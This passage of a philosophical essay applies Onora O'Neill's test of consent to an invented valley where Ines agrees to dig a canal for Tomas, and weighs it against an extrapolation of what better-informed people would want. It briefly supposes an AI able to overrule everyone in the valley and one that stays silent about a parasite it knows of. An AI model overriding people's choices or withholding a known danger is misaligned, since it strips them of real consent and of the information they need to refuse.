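By O'Neill's test, we should improve Ines's position before we treat her agreement as consent. The valley could start a seed bank, put the gates under joint control and find someone to sit with her father. O'Neill mentioned similar protections that many countries have in commerce, such as rules against fraud, bankruptcy laws that keep debtors from starving, and welfare for people with dependents. With this help, Ines might accept the winter work for the same reasons as the simulated households, or she might ask for wages.

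Tomas may be a considerate man who has never shut a gate on anyone. O'Neill accepted that there may be no injustice where the strong reliably restrain themselves, but she wrote that institutions that rely too heavily on such restraint "cannot reliably avoid injustice". She was writing about families and markets, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI that could overrule everyone in the valley, however good its intentions.

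O'Neill called her principles "highly indeterminate" and did not expect them to give a formula for making choices. Her test doesn't specify how much someone must stand to lose by refusing before we should say that they can't refuse. Losing a harvest is clearly enough, and losing Tomas's good opinion probably isn't, but paying a tenth more for seed is harder to judge. The test may also leave a dispute unsettled. If Ines can refuse to dig without wages and Tomas can refuse to pay them, the canal may fill with silt while they argue, whereas the extrapolation at least returned an answer. And if Ines's father is too ill to understand the choice, someone has to refuse or accept for him, and we must again ask whether that person represents him fairly.

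The test can also leave people's mistakes uncorrected. Suppose the silt contains a parasite that nobody in the valley has heard of. The seed bank is open and Ines could say no, but she agrees to dig and falls ill. An extrapolation in which people knew more would have corrected this mistake, because people who knew about the parasite would have wanted everyone to wear boots.

O'Neill's account does cover some kinds of ignorance. If Tomas knew about the parasite and hid it, he would be deceiving Ines, and O'Neill thought people were less able to refuse when others control what they hear. An AI that knew about the parasite and said nothing would take advantage of Ines's ignorance in much the same way, so it should tell her. But Ines may understand the warning and not believe it. If she then chooses to dig barefoot, O'Neill's test gives us no reason to overrule her, even if the extrapolation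 correctly predicts that she will wish we had.
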